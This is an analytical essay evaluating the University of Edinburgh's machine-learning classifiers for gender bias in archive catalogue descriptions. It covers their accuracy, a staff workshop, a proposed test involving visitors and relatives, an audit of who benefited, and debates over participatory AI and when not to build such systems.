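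The omission and stereotype classifier represents each description by its words, ignoring their order and giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere in the catalogue. It can learn that "mistress" often goes with an omission, but it can't easily detect whether the woman's name follows. The team built four versions to test whether spotting words such as "Lady" or "father" would help a program find bias. The simplest version uses only the words in the description, while the others also use the output of the word classifier, the name classifier or both.

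Havens and colleagues avoided pre-trained models, which have already learned from huge amounts of other text, because they knew of no way to separate the biases learned from that text from biases in the catalogue. If such a model flagged an entry, nobody could be sure whether the reason lay in Edinburgh's descriptions or in the online text used to train the model. Simpler models also take little computing power to retrain when staff object to a label.

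This is a good reason for a study of one catalogue's language, but a weaker one for an archive that mainly wants to miss as little as possible. A pre-trained model has been trained on more ways of saying the same thing, which might help with omissions because their wording varies. Havens (2022), in *Towards Gender Biased Language Classification*, considered testing whether pre-training improved performance. The 2025 paper leaves that comparison to future work, so it is unclear how much the choice reduced accuracy.

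Havens and colleagues call their models "sandcastles", meaning things researchers build to start a discussion rather than to last, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished products. But Newcastle is due to use them on its own catalogues, so their errors may soon have practical effects.

### Why the comparison with people flatters the model

The team trained each classifier on four-fifths of the descriptions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every description had been used for testing. The table gives the F1 scores.

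| What the team compared | Omission | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 0.429 | 0.426 |
| Annotators with the merged labels | 0.757 | 0.815 |
| Simplest model with the merged labels | 0.663 | 0.832 |
| Best model with the merged labels | 0.682 | 0.843 |

Havens and colleagues point out that the models scored well above the annotators' agreement with one another. But the models were compared with the merged annotations and the annotators with each other, so the gap doesn't show that the software is better than people at finding bias. Suppose the merged set contains ten omissions, five marked by Ada and the other five by Carol. Ada and Carol score 0 against each other, although the merged set includes every mark they made. A model that finds six of the ten and makes no wrong flags scores 0.75.

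Models can score higher than the agreement between people, even when both are measured against the same labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who judged by the same rule but decided partly by chance. A model learned from 1,000 of their labels, half from each. Over 100 runs, it agreed with the annotators at an average F1 of 0.67, while they agreed with each other at 0.58. The model scored higher only because it always gave the likelier answer, whereas each annotator sometimes gave the other one.

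The task was also easier for the Edinburgh model in one respect. The omission and stereotype classifier labels whole descriptions, so its score can't fall because of a wrongly chosen phrase, as an annotator's can.

The annotators' agreement with the merged labels is a better comparison. By that measure, the best model did worse than the average annotator on omissions and slightly better on stereotypes. This comparison favours the annotators, because most of the merged labels are theirs. Recall avoids that problem. The model found 57% of the merged omissions, while the average annotator found 63%. For stereotypes, the figures were 77% and 69%. The model, which had learned from the work of five trained readers, was therefore roughly as thorough as one of them.

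The small differences between versions of the model don't mean much. Havens, Hosker and colleagues (2023) reported in a July talk, *Collaboration Across the Archival and Computational Sciences*, that labels for gendered words helped most with omissions and labels for names and jobs with stereotypes. In the 2025 scores the reverse is true, by margins of 0.006 and 0.002.

### From scores to missed entries

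F1 scores hide how many entries a system gets wrong, but anyone can work this out from precision and recall. Recall gives the number found. The number of wrong flags is:

wrong flags = number found × (1 ÷ precision − 1)

The version that did best on omissions had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.571. For every 1,000 descriptions labeled as omissions in the merged set, it finds 571 and wrongly flags about 105 others (571 ÷ 0.845 − 571). The table gives the same calculation for the version that did best on stereotypes, which had a precision of 0.930 and a recall of 0.771.

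| Per 1,000 labelled descriptions | Omissions | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 571 | 771 |
| Missed | 429 | 229 |
| Wrong flags added | 105 | 58 |

Wrong flags take up archivists' time. At a minute each, checking 105 of them would take less than two hours. Misses create no work for archivists, who may never learn of them, but they affect the people described and readers. If the model misses an entry that calls a woman only "Mrs" and a surname, her first name stays missing, and a great-granddaughter who searches for it won't find her. The model is also weaker at detecting omissions, the problem that archivists had asked the researchers to look for.

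This balance is probably wrong for an archive, because the system makes far more misses, which are hard to notice, than wrong flags, which a person can correct. The team chose its models by F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Compared with the simplest version, the best one finds 32 more omissions per 1,000 and adds about 16 wrong flags. Most archives should accept that trade, and they could go further by lowering the confidence threshold at which the model flags a description.

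"Found" and "wrong" here mean only that the model's output matched or did not match the merged labels. The average annotator missed more than a third of the merged omissions, so some of the 105 wrong flags may well be omissions that every annotator overlooked. Others may be harmless descriptions that share a few words with biased ones, and a person would have to read the flagged descriptions to tell which are which.

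The uneven spread of stereotype flags across collections is another reason to doubt the stereotype score. A worksheet the team made for the workshop ranks collections by their number of stereotype flags. The top collection had 919 and the tenth had five, so a few collections, perhaps even one, account for most of the flags. A model can do well on such data by learning the habits of one cataloguer. The paper describes each test set as a unique fifth of the descriptions, but does not state whether collections were kept whole. If descriptions from the same collection appeared in both training and testing, the score could fall sharply on a catalogue whose cataloguers had different habits. Testing the model on collections left out of training would show whether it does.

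### Ten members of staff and two worksheets

The team emailed 14 people who worked on the university's heritage collections, and ten came to the workshop. In a questionnaire, six gave their job as archivist, one as curator, one as librarian and one as manager. They described their gender as "female", "cisgender female" or "female-ish". The paper appeared in 2025, but the workshop had probably taken place by July 2023, because the talk given that month already listed what the models could and couldn't do for archivists.

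The workshop lasted two hours. After an introduction, participants spent an hour on the labels, using a worksheet with definitions on one side and three labelled descriptions on the other. The researchers asked participants whether they agreed with the labels, how they would use them and what was missing. After a break, they spent 40 minutes on a second worksheet with tables of the collections with the most flags and charts of the results. For the last five minutes, participants discussed what to share with visitors.

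The three descriptions and their labels came from the training data, and the second worksheet gave totals from the models but no individual flags. Participants therefore judged the list of labels and the idea of a detection system, but had little chance to check whether the software was right about any particular entry. They noticed this, and one suggested running the models on collections that staff already knew, to see whether they would "pick up on things that we know are in those collections". Others agreed. That test would take little effort and should be done before any archive relies on the flags.

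### What the staff said

Participants worried at first about losing "Mrs" as a clue to who a woman was, but one also wanted the system to find every "Mrs", because each was "potentially a partner that needs further exploration". Because the same flag can look like a threat or a research lead, an archive should state beside each one that it is a prompt to look again.

One participant complained that "housekeeping" had no occupation label, and thought that "coronation", which the label also missed, hinted at Elizabeth II's occupation. An accuracy score could not reveal this fault, because a model that matched the reference labels perfectly would repeat it. Havens and colleagues accept that the label reinforced a bias it was meant to counter. Correcting the fault would mean changing the label's definition and relabelling the text, since retraining on the same labels would leave it in place.

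Staff disagreed most about stereotypes. They asked how the team had defined the label and wanted more examples. One said that a stereotype changes with people and culture, so "it seems really hard to define what it is". The model scored best on this label. A high score shows that a program has learned how the annotators use a word, but its users may use the word differently.

Participants were also less interested in some of what the software did well. Two of them wanted it to mark only the gendered pronouns based on an assumption about somebody's gender. The word classifier found 99% of the labelled pronouns but only 23% of the generalisations, the category intended for such assumptions. Another participant thought the labels were most useful in combination, because they gave a picture of the whole catalogue.

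Participants disagreed about what the totals in a second worksheet table meant. One was "absolutely fascinated" to see the papers of Godfrey Thomson, whose early work she connected with eugenics, among the collections with the most flags. She wasn't surprised to see the Roslin Slide Collection there, since its images date from the height of empire. A colleague suspected that the Roslin numbers came from "some complicated problem with the data".

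Both could be right. The team had trained the models on gender bias, so a high count for Thomson's papers doesn't show that the software had detected eugenics. The table also ranked collections by total flags, so a large collection could rank above a small one with a higher rate of bias. The participant who recognised the names rightly said that staff would have to investigate further. People who expect to find bias in a collection can easily take a high number as confirmation.

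Nobody at the workshop asked about or discussed the chart of correct, missed and wrong flags. The chart covered only the word classifier, so this silence doesn't show that archivists are indifferent to accuracy. People who ignore a chart about pronouns may still care a great deal about how many women the software overlooks, but no chart showed the participants that the system would miss more than four in ten labelled omissions.

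What participants did want was a system that marks entries for a person to review. One thought it could let staff revise old descriptions "more quickly and with less labor". They also suggested uses that don't depend on each flag being right:

- The results could inform a guide for students and volunteers who write descriptions.
- Staff could use them to notice their own habits, or phrases they had copied from older catalogues.
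- Managers could use the totals as "an evidence base" when asking for money to hire cataloguers.

The last of these needs some care, because a wrong total can support a funding request just as well as a right one.

### How far the workshop can be trusted

Havens and colleagues acknowledge that discomfort during the discussion may have made staff less willing to speak. Their silence is therefore hard to interpret. Participants who said nothing about the accuracy chart may have found it dull, or they may not have wanted to admit that they didn't understand it. Some may have disliked a label but kept quiet because they had written similar descriptions themselves. At least one manager was in the room, which probably made it harder to criticise the archive's work.

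As a precaution, the researchers let participants check the transcript, used their written notes and a questionnaire as well as the discussion, and showed them the findings before publication. These steps help to catch misquotation but are less likely to reveal an objection that a participant had decided not to make in front of colleagues.

All ten worked for the institution that holds the catalogue, and the four who didn't come may have been busier or less interested in the project. The only other people to try the materials were three doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, in a pilot. One of them said the charts were a reminder that a description isn't "some sort of neutral, objective tag". This is useful evidence that flags could change how researchers read a catalogue, but it comes from one academic. The pilot included no family historians, and nobody took part as a person described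 in the catalogue or as a relative of one.

Workshops of this kind are good at finding problems the designers hadn't thought of. The ten participants discovered that "housekeeping" had no occupation label, but a sample of ten is too small to estimate how many archivists would use the system or how often they would agree with it.

The DE-BIAS project's tests had a similar limit, although they produced more changes to the software. *D4.2 Evaluation of the DE-BIAS tool* (Rose, 2024) reports 22 survey responses from four events for people who work in heritage or hope to. Of the 11 respondents in the main group who tried the standalone tool, 91% found it easy to use, but their complaints were more informative. Dutch users found that the tool flagged "zwart" and "wit" (black and white) when the words described clothes, and the developers fixed this before a later event. Others wanted to know why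 the tool had flagged a term and what to do next. The developers rewrote the report users receive and added a table of the terms found in each file.

Edinburgh's archivists would probably also ask why a description was flagged. The omission and stereotype classifier flags a whole description without marking the words responsible. The cause is usually easy to find in a title, which averages about 11 words in the labelled data. Biographical descriptions average about 130 words, and an archivist who can't find the problem in one may decide that the flag is a mistake.

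These events tested only how easy the DE-BIAS tool was to use. The project assessed the tool's accuracy separately, partly through crowdsourcing campaigns. If participants see only the terms the tool flagged, they can't report what it missed, so their answers can measure precision but not recall.

### A test that includes readers and the people described

A better test would ask archivists, catalogue visitors and people with a personal connection to the entries to judge the same descriptions. One Edinburgh participant suggested starting with the staff who answer visitors' enquiries, who could also help to recruit the visitors. The third group could include living people named in the catalogue, relatives of the dead, and members of communities that have asked for changes, such as the Traveller who wrote to the archive. It might work like this:

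1. **Choose new collections.** The team picks collections that played no part in training, preferably some at Newcastle as well as Edinburgh.
2. **Mix the descriptions.** It selects 200 that the system has flagged and 200 that it hasn't, and doesn't tell the readers which are which.
3. **Read alone.** Each person marks what seems biased or missing and writes a short reason, before seeing any flags or hearing anyone else's opinion.
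4. **Compare by group.** The team reports separately how often the system agreed with archivists, with visitors and with people connected to the entries.
5. **Show the flags.** Everyone then sees what the system flagged and discusses which mistakes matter most.

Measuring recall requires readers to judge unflagged descriptions as well as flagged ones. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 descriptions, the system flags 1,000 of them, and readers judge a sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged descriptions. They find bias in 160 of the flagged ones, which suggests about 800 biased descriptions among all those flagged. They also find bias in ten of the unflagged ones, which suggests about 450 among the other 9,000. The system has found about 800 of 1,250 biased descriptions, or 64%. Because the sample includes so few unflagged descriptions, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from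 about 50% to 79%. A team that needs a more precise estimate would need to read more of them.

This wouldn't be very expensive. If three people from each group read each description, and each person reads 50, a group needs 24 people. Paying visitors and people connected to the entries for two hours each, at the rate Edinburgh paid its annotators, would cost about £1,780. That is a third of what the hired annotators cost, although recruitment and staff time would add to the total.

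Relatives should also read the entries about their own families, separately from the random sample. They may know things that no annotator could get from the text. A daughter might recall that her mother ran the laboratory that the catalogue credits to her father. The system can't detect that omission if the entry never mentions the mother, and its 57% recall doesn't account for such cases because they aren't in the reference labels. The researchers would need to check relatives' accounts against other records where possible, since families also have reasons to embellish.

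Some relatives will find this reading upsetting, so they should know beforehand what kind of material to expect and be able to stop without losing their pay. Archivists need protection from having to judge their own work in front of colleagues, so Edinburgh and Newcastle staff could begin with each other's catalogues. They would know less about those collections, so each archive's staff should still review a sample of their own entries, in writing and without a manager present.

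Before anyone sees the results, the archive should decide what would make it change or abandon the system. For example, if the system misses more than half of what any one group marks, the archive might agree not to use the flags to choose which collections to revise. Without such a rule, good agreement with archivists could hide poor agreement with the people described in the entries, and the archive could choose whichever score it preferred.

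## Checking who benefited

An archive can test a bias-detection system carefully and still not know whether the system helped anyone. For example, the system might find most of the omissions in a catalogue, but staff might never have time to correct them. To find out who benefited, someone has to audit the project after it ends by going back to the list of stakeholders and recording what happened to each group.

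### Five questions for each group

The auditor asks the same questions about every group:

1. Did the project name the group as a stakeholder?
2. Did anyone consult it?
3. Could it change a decision?
4. Did its members receive pay or credit?
5. Is the group better off?

Almost any research team can say that its participants had influence, so the best evidence is a decision that changed, with a record of who asked for the change. Suggestions the researchers rejected are also useful, because they show the limits of that influence.

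Giving people credit can conflict with keeping their comments confidential. Havens and colleagues refer to the staff at their workshop by codes such as "P1" and thank the university's Heritage Collections teams as a whole. This protected any staff who criticised the archive, but it also means that none of them can claim the work under their own name. An auditor should record both that a name is missing and why.

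Whether a group is better off depends on what would have happened without the system. At Edinburgh, one alternative was to read the whole catalogue by hand. Havens reports that labelling a fifth of its text took 400 hours, so the rest would take about 1,600, or roughly £30,000 at the hired annotators' hourly rate. One reader looking only for omissions and stereotypes could do it for much less. The software benefits the archive insofar as it saves this money, but the archive also has to consider the omissions that the model missed and a human reader would have caught.

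The auditor should give a source and a date for each answer, and write "no" only with evidence. Conference papers are short, so a group missing from one paper may appear in the thesis, an appendix or a later article. If the answer isn't in any of these, the auditor can ask the team.

### The audit at Edinburgh

The Edinburgh project is easier to audit than most because in 2020 Havens and colleagues published a list of their remaining tasks, such as finding visitors to talk to about the catalogue. They were also preparing a survey to compare attitudes to bias and neutrality at the archive with those at other UK archives. In the table below, "not established" means the published evidence does not settle the question.

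| Group | Named in 2020? | Consulted? | Could it change a decision? | Pay or credit? | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Yes | They ran the project | Yes, most of them | A doctorate, papers and an award | Yes |
| Annotators | Not as a separate group | The team hired them to label text | Yes, through their labels | Wages, and credit by name | They earned money; further benefits not established |
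| Current archive staff | Yes | Yes, in interviews and workshops | Yes, they prompted the "Omission" label | Thanks as a team; one co-wrote a conference paper | They saw possible uses; results not established |
| The archive and its university | Yes | Yes, through staff | Yes, over how staff use the flags | Credit as a partner | They have a rough measure of bias, which they lacked before |
| Visitors | Yes | Planned in 2020, but the later workshop was for staff | Not established | Not established | Not established |
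| People described | Yes | No, the team wrote a data biography instead | Only by asking for removal | Not established | Only if staff improve their entries |

The researchers' gains are the easiest to document. Havens lists her thesis, an honourable mention that placed the 2025 paper in the top 5%, and talks to galleries and research libraries in *Publications*. The project was a doctorate, so there is nothing wrong with these gains. But researchers also write the published record, so anyone who uses publications to check who benefited will tend to find more about researchers than about anyone else.

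The annotators received credit as well as wages. For example, Havens (2024) describes a teaching dataset and names annotators who labelled its text.

Archive staff had the clearest influence of anyone outside the research team. Rachel Hosker, the University Archivist, co-wrote the 2023 conference paper with Havens and others, which is stronger credit than an acknowledgement. It is harder to say what staff have gained. At the workshop they described possible uses, such as supporting requests for more cataloguers, and one hoped the results would show that "there is a skill to this". An auditor could ask whether the university has hired anyone because of the figures.

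The researchers had also planned to speak to visitors, but it is less clear whether they did. Staff at the workshop were still recommending that someone speak to users, which suggests that the conversations hadn't taken place by then. This matters because the method allows a data biography only as a substitute for people whom researchers can't work with, such as the dead, and visitors to the archive's reading room aren't in that group.

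The project also set out to empower people who do not identify as male. Women had a large part in it as researchers, annotators and workshop participants, but it isn't clear what influence trans and non-binary people had. An auditor shouldn't guess at participants' identities to fill this gap, because some may have had good reasons not to disclose them.

### The models at Newcastle

The use of the models at Newcastle University is a second chance to find out whether they help anyone. The university's *National Archives funding success for project challenging gender bias in the archive* (2024) describes a project funded by a research grant from the UK's National Archives. Stacy Gillis, head of the university's Gender Research Group, leads the project and is working with Havens and Ian Johnson, the head of Special Collections.

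The university gives the example of an archive that belonged to Sir Charles and Lady Mary Trevelyan. It came to the library in 1967, and the catalogue calls it the Charles Philips Trevelyan Archive. The title clearly omits Lady Mary. Someone who knows the collection can see this at once, but a model has little evidence of the omission because the title contains only a man's name.

The models may still be useful there. Havens and colleagues argue that a model trained on outsiders' labels can alert staff to biases they hadn't considered. It is unclear whether this has happened at Newcastle, because the public announcements describe the project but give no findings. *Inclusive Collections, Inclusive Libraries*, a notice from the association Research Libraries UK, shows that the work was under way by February 2025. Havens also lists a panel talk that July on using machine learning to address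 gender bias in catalogue descriptions.

Newcastle could make a later audit much easier by saving a copy of the catalogue before anyone revises it and recording what prompted each change. Auditors would need the copy to count how many women's names the project had added, and the record to tell whether the software or an archivist working unaided had found those omissions.

### Token participation and its critics

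Some critics think participation in AI projects mainly benefits the organisations that run them. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", or token participation, in which people take part without influencing any decision. They pointed out that many people already participate in machine learning as unacknowledged workers, for example by labelling data, and that this gives them no power over the result.

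In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned of co-optation, in which an organisation adopts the language and methods of participation for its own purposes. They wanted participation to lead to collective safety and shared ownership, not just collect individual opinions. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) cite the paper in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* when they write that companies often exploit participation to maximise profits.

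Lupetti and colleagues reviewed research on participatory AI from leading journals and conferences in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They judged it by the principles of design justice, which emphasise the experience and leadership of the communities a system affects most. They describe most participatory AI as performative, because people give advice on particular settings while others make the main design decisions. They support this sweeping judgement by citing earlier critiques rather than a count of their own.

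Their explanation of how this happens is more useful. Drawing on work by Thomas Lodato and Carl DiSalvo, they argue that developers have often made the important decisions before participants arrive, so the workshops mainly make the system easier to introduce. An archive could hold a thoughtful workshop about a detection system it had already bought, with Travellers who were well paid to take part, and they would still have no say over whether the archive used it.

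They also argue that a design workshop isn't neutral, because it has its own social customs and can put off people who don't share them. Edinburgh's workshop made even professional archivists uncomfortable. It might be harder for a relative of someone in the catalogue, with no experience of such meetings.

### What official guidance recommends and what companies do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the reasons official bodies give for involving people with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the United Nations and Amnesty International. The documents gave five main reasons for involving stakeholders:

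- to give affected people more power over decisions
- to help developers understand the social setting of a system
- to anticipate risks
- to increase understanding and trust
- to let the public examine and monitor the system

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies involved stakeholders mainly to make products more valuable to customers or to comply with rules. The team concludes that this involvement contributes little to the aims in the guidance, and that commercial incentives discourage companies from going further.

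This is partly because companies usually develop software using methods that involve working closely with customers and users. A company can consult these people constantly without meeting anyone who is affected by the product but doesn't use it. For example, a company selling a bias-detection system to archives would probably talk to archivists, but not to the people described in their catalogues.

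The survey has some weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they relied on related skills and on what people said about their own experience. The interviewees were volunteers from the survey. But most questions asked about one system the respondent had worked on, which makes it harder for respondents to describe good intentions as if they were practice.

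The comparison also leaves out companies' own guidance, because Kallina and colleagues wanted to know what non-commercial bodies recommend, so it can't show that companies broke their own promises. It does show that a company can truthfully say it involves stakeholders while doing little of what the official guidance recommends. This could become more common if companies cite participation as evidence that they comply with the law. The EU's AI Act already encourages them to involve stakeholders in design.

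An earlier study by Groves and others found something similar. The practitioners they spoke to favoured public participation and knew how to do it well, but rarely reported any at work, mostly because of the time and money it required. Companies whose staff are less interested may well do even less.

### The case for partial participation

Consulting people can improve a project even when it falls well short of shared ownership. Edinburgh's archivists had no vote on the labels, but their advice led to the "Omission" label. If the researchers had waited until they could work fully with all five groups, they might never have learned how much was missing.

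Waiting also has drawbacks for other people. A reader who looks up the woman in the group portrait with Picasso still finds only "his mistress". Elderly relatives who could have supplied a missing name may die. Developers may carry on in the meantime and, without even a limited consultation, build a system based only on their own opinions. Even Lupetti and colleagues, who share many of the critics' concerns, acknowledge having to balance their ideals against the short timetables and limited budgets of funded research.

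This defence applies best to participants who changed something. Kallina and colleagues cite a warning that involving people but giving them little authority should not automatically count as ethical progress. The defence also assumes that the system would go ahead without them. If a consultation helps a harmful system win approval, the participants would have done better to stay away. People who feel used may also turn down the next invitation, even from a better project.

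Partial participation is therefore worth having if researchers say accurately who took part and what they changed.

### One model for many settings

Participation is much harder to arrange for a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other people adapt to their own tasks. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh, who had worked on the feminicide project, and her colleagues argue that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant for every purpose. An archive, a bank and a hospital might all use the same model, but they would have almost no stakeholders in common. Lupetti and colleagues describe the same tension between participation, which produces knowledge about one place and its people, and foundation models, which developers want to work in many places and fields.

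Archives already face this problem. In July 2025, Havens gave a talk on evaluating catalogue records that ChatGPT had generated for community archives' material. Community members can correct a record that describes them badly, but they can't change how OpenAI trained the model, and similar wording may appear in another archive's records.

Suresh and her colleagues propose a layer between the general model and each use. In this layer, people in one field, such as journalism or clinical care, would develop shared tools and rules with the communities their work affects. This would give those communities something more definite to discuss and save each organisation from starting from scratch.

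For archives, the middle layer could be a group of institutions and community organisations that agrees on what counts as an omission and tests every new model on the same catalogue entries. Each archive would still decide what to do about its own flags. This seems more realistic than asking Travellers to help train a foundation model, but it wouldn't remove biases the model had already learned. The group could also become as distant as the boards that set cataloguing standards, with terms that a local community can't change. It would need a way for a community to object to a shared rule and get an exception from an archive.

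### Signs an outsider can check

People outside a project can often check what the team publishes for signs of token participation, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The team had already built or bought the system when it first met participants | Dates in the grant, papers and code | Participants were deciding whether to keep it |
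| The team names no decision that participants changed | The description of the method and results | Participants agreed with the original plan |
| The team reports praise but no objections | Quotations from participants | Critics asked the team not to quote them |
| A group appears in the plan but not in the evaluation | The first and last papers, side by side | Its part is in a thesis or another report |
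| The team refers to "the community" without saying how many people took part or who chose them | The description of participants | Details could put people in danger |
| Participants never received the results | The partner organisation's website and newsletters | The team reported back in person |

One sign isn't enough to condemn a project, but several together are reason to ask the team for an explanation. Edinburgh does well on most of them. The researchers name a label that staff prompted and report objections, and they showed participants the findings before publication. But the fourth sign applies to visitors, so an auditor should ask what happened to the plan to speak to them.

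Companies are harder to check because they often publish much less about how they develop a product. If a company cites its consultations as evidence that a product is fair, a customer such as an archive can ask, before signing a contract, which decision those consultations changed.

### When not to build

An audit comes too late to help decide whether to build a system. The Edinburgh method allows for not building one, but Havens and colleagues didn't explain how to weigh the harms against the benefits. In their 2025 paper, they warn against what Meredith Broussard calls "technochauvinism", the assumption that computers always offer the best solution.

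An archive with a small catalogue may not need its own system. Reading 2,000 descriptions at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, a fraction of the time Edinburgh spent on labelling before it could train any models. The archive could use Edinburgh's models instead, but testing them on 400 of the archive's own descriptions would mean reading a fifth of the catalogue anyway.

An archive also shouldn't build a system if nobody will have time to act on what it flags. The researchers would get a paper and the archive would get a list of problems, but the people described would be no better off. A one-off count of problems might be worthwhile to support a request for staff, but reading a sample by hand could provide it more cheaply.

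Detection can itself be dangerous, because a system that searched old records for signs that people were gay or trans could expose someone who is still alive or reveal something a family doesn't know. The archive would need a very good reason to take that risk with people who can't consent, and making its catalogue easier to revise probably isn't one. The archive should also stop if the community concerned understands the plan and rejects it, unless it can show that leaving the wording alone would do that community more harm.

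Some of these problems become clear only after work begins, so it helps if a project is easy to stop. Havens and colleagues recommend trying simple, inexpensive models with the people who would use them before investing in larger ones. Someone must also be willing to stop the project. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on a working model is poorly placed to make that decision, and so is a company that has already found a buyer. The archive and representatives of the people affected should be able to end the project without the developers' agreement.

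If an archive decides against a detection system, its archivists can still add notes to the catalogue, search it for known terms and ask readers to report problems. Newcastle can add Lady Mary's name to the title of the Trevelyan archive without using a model.
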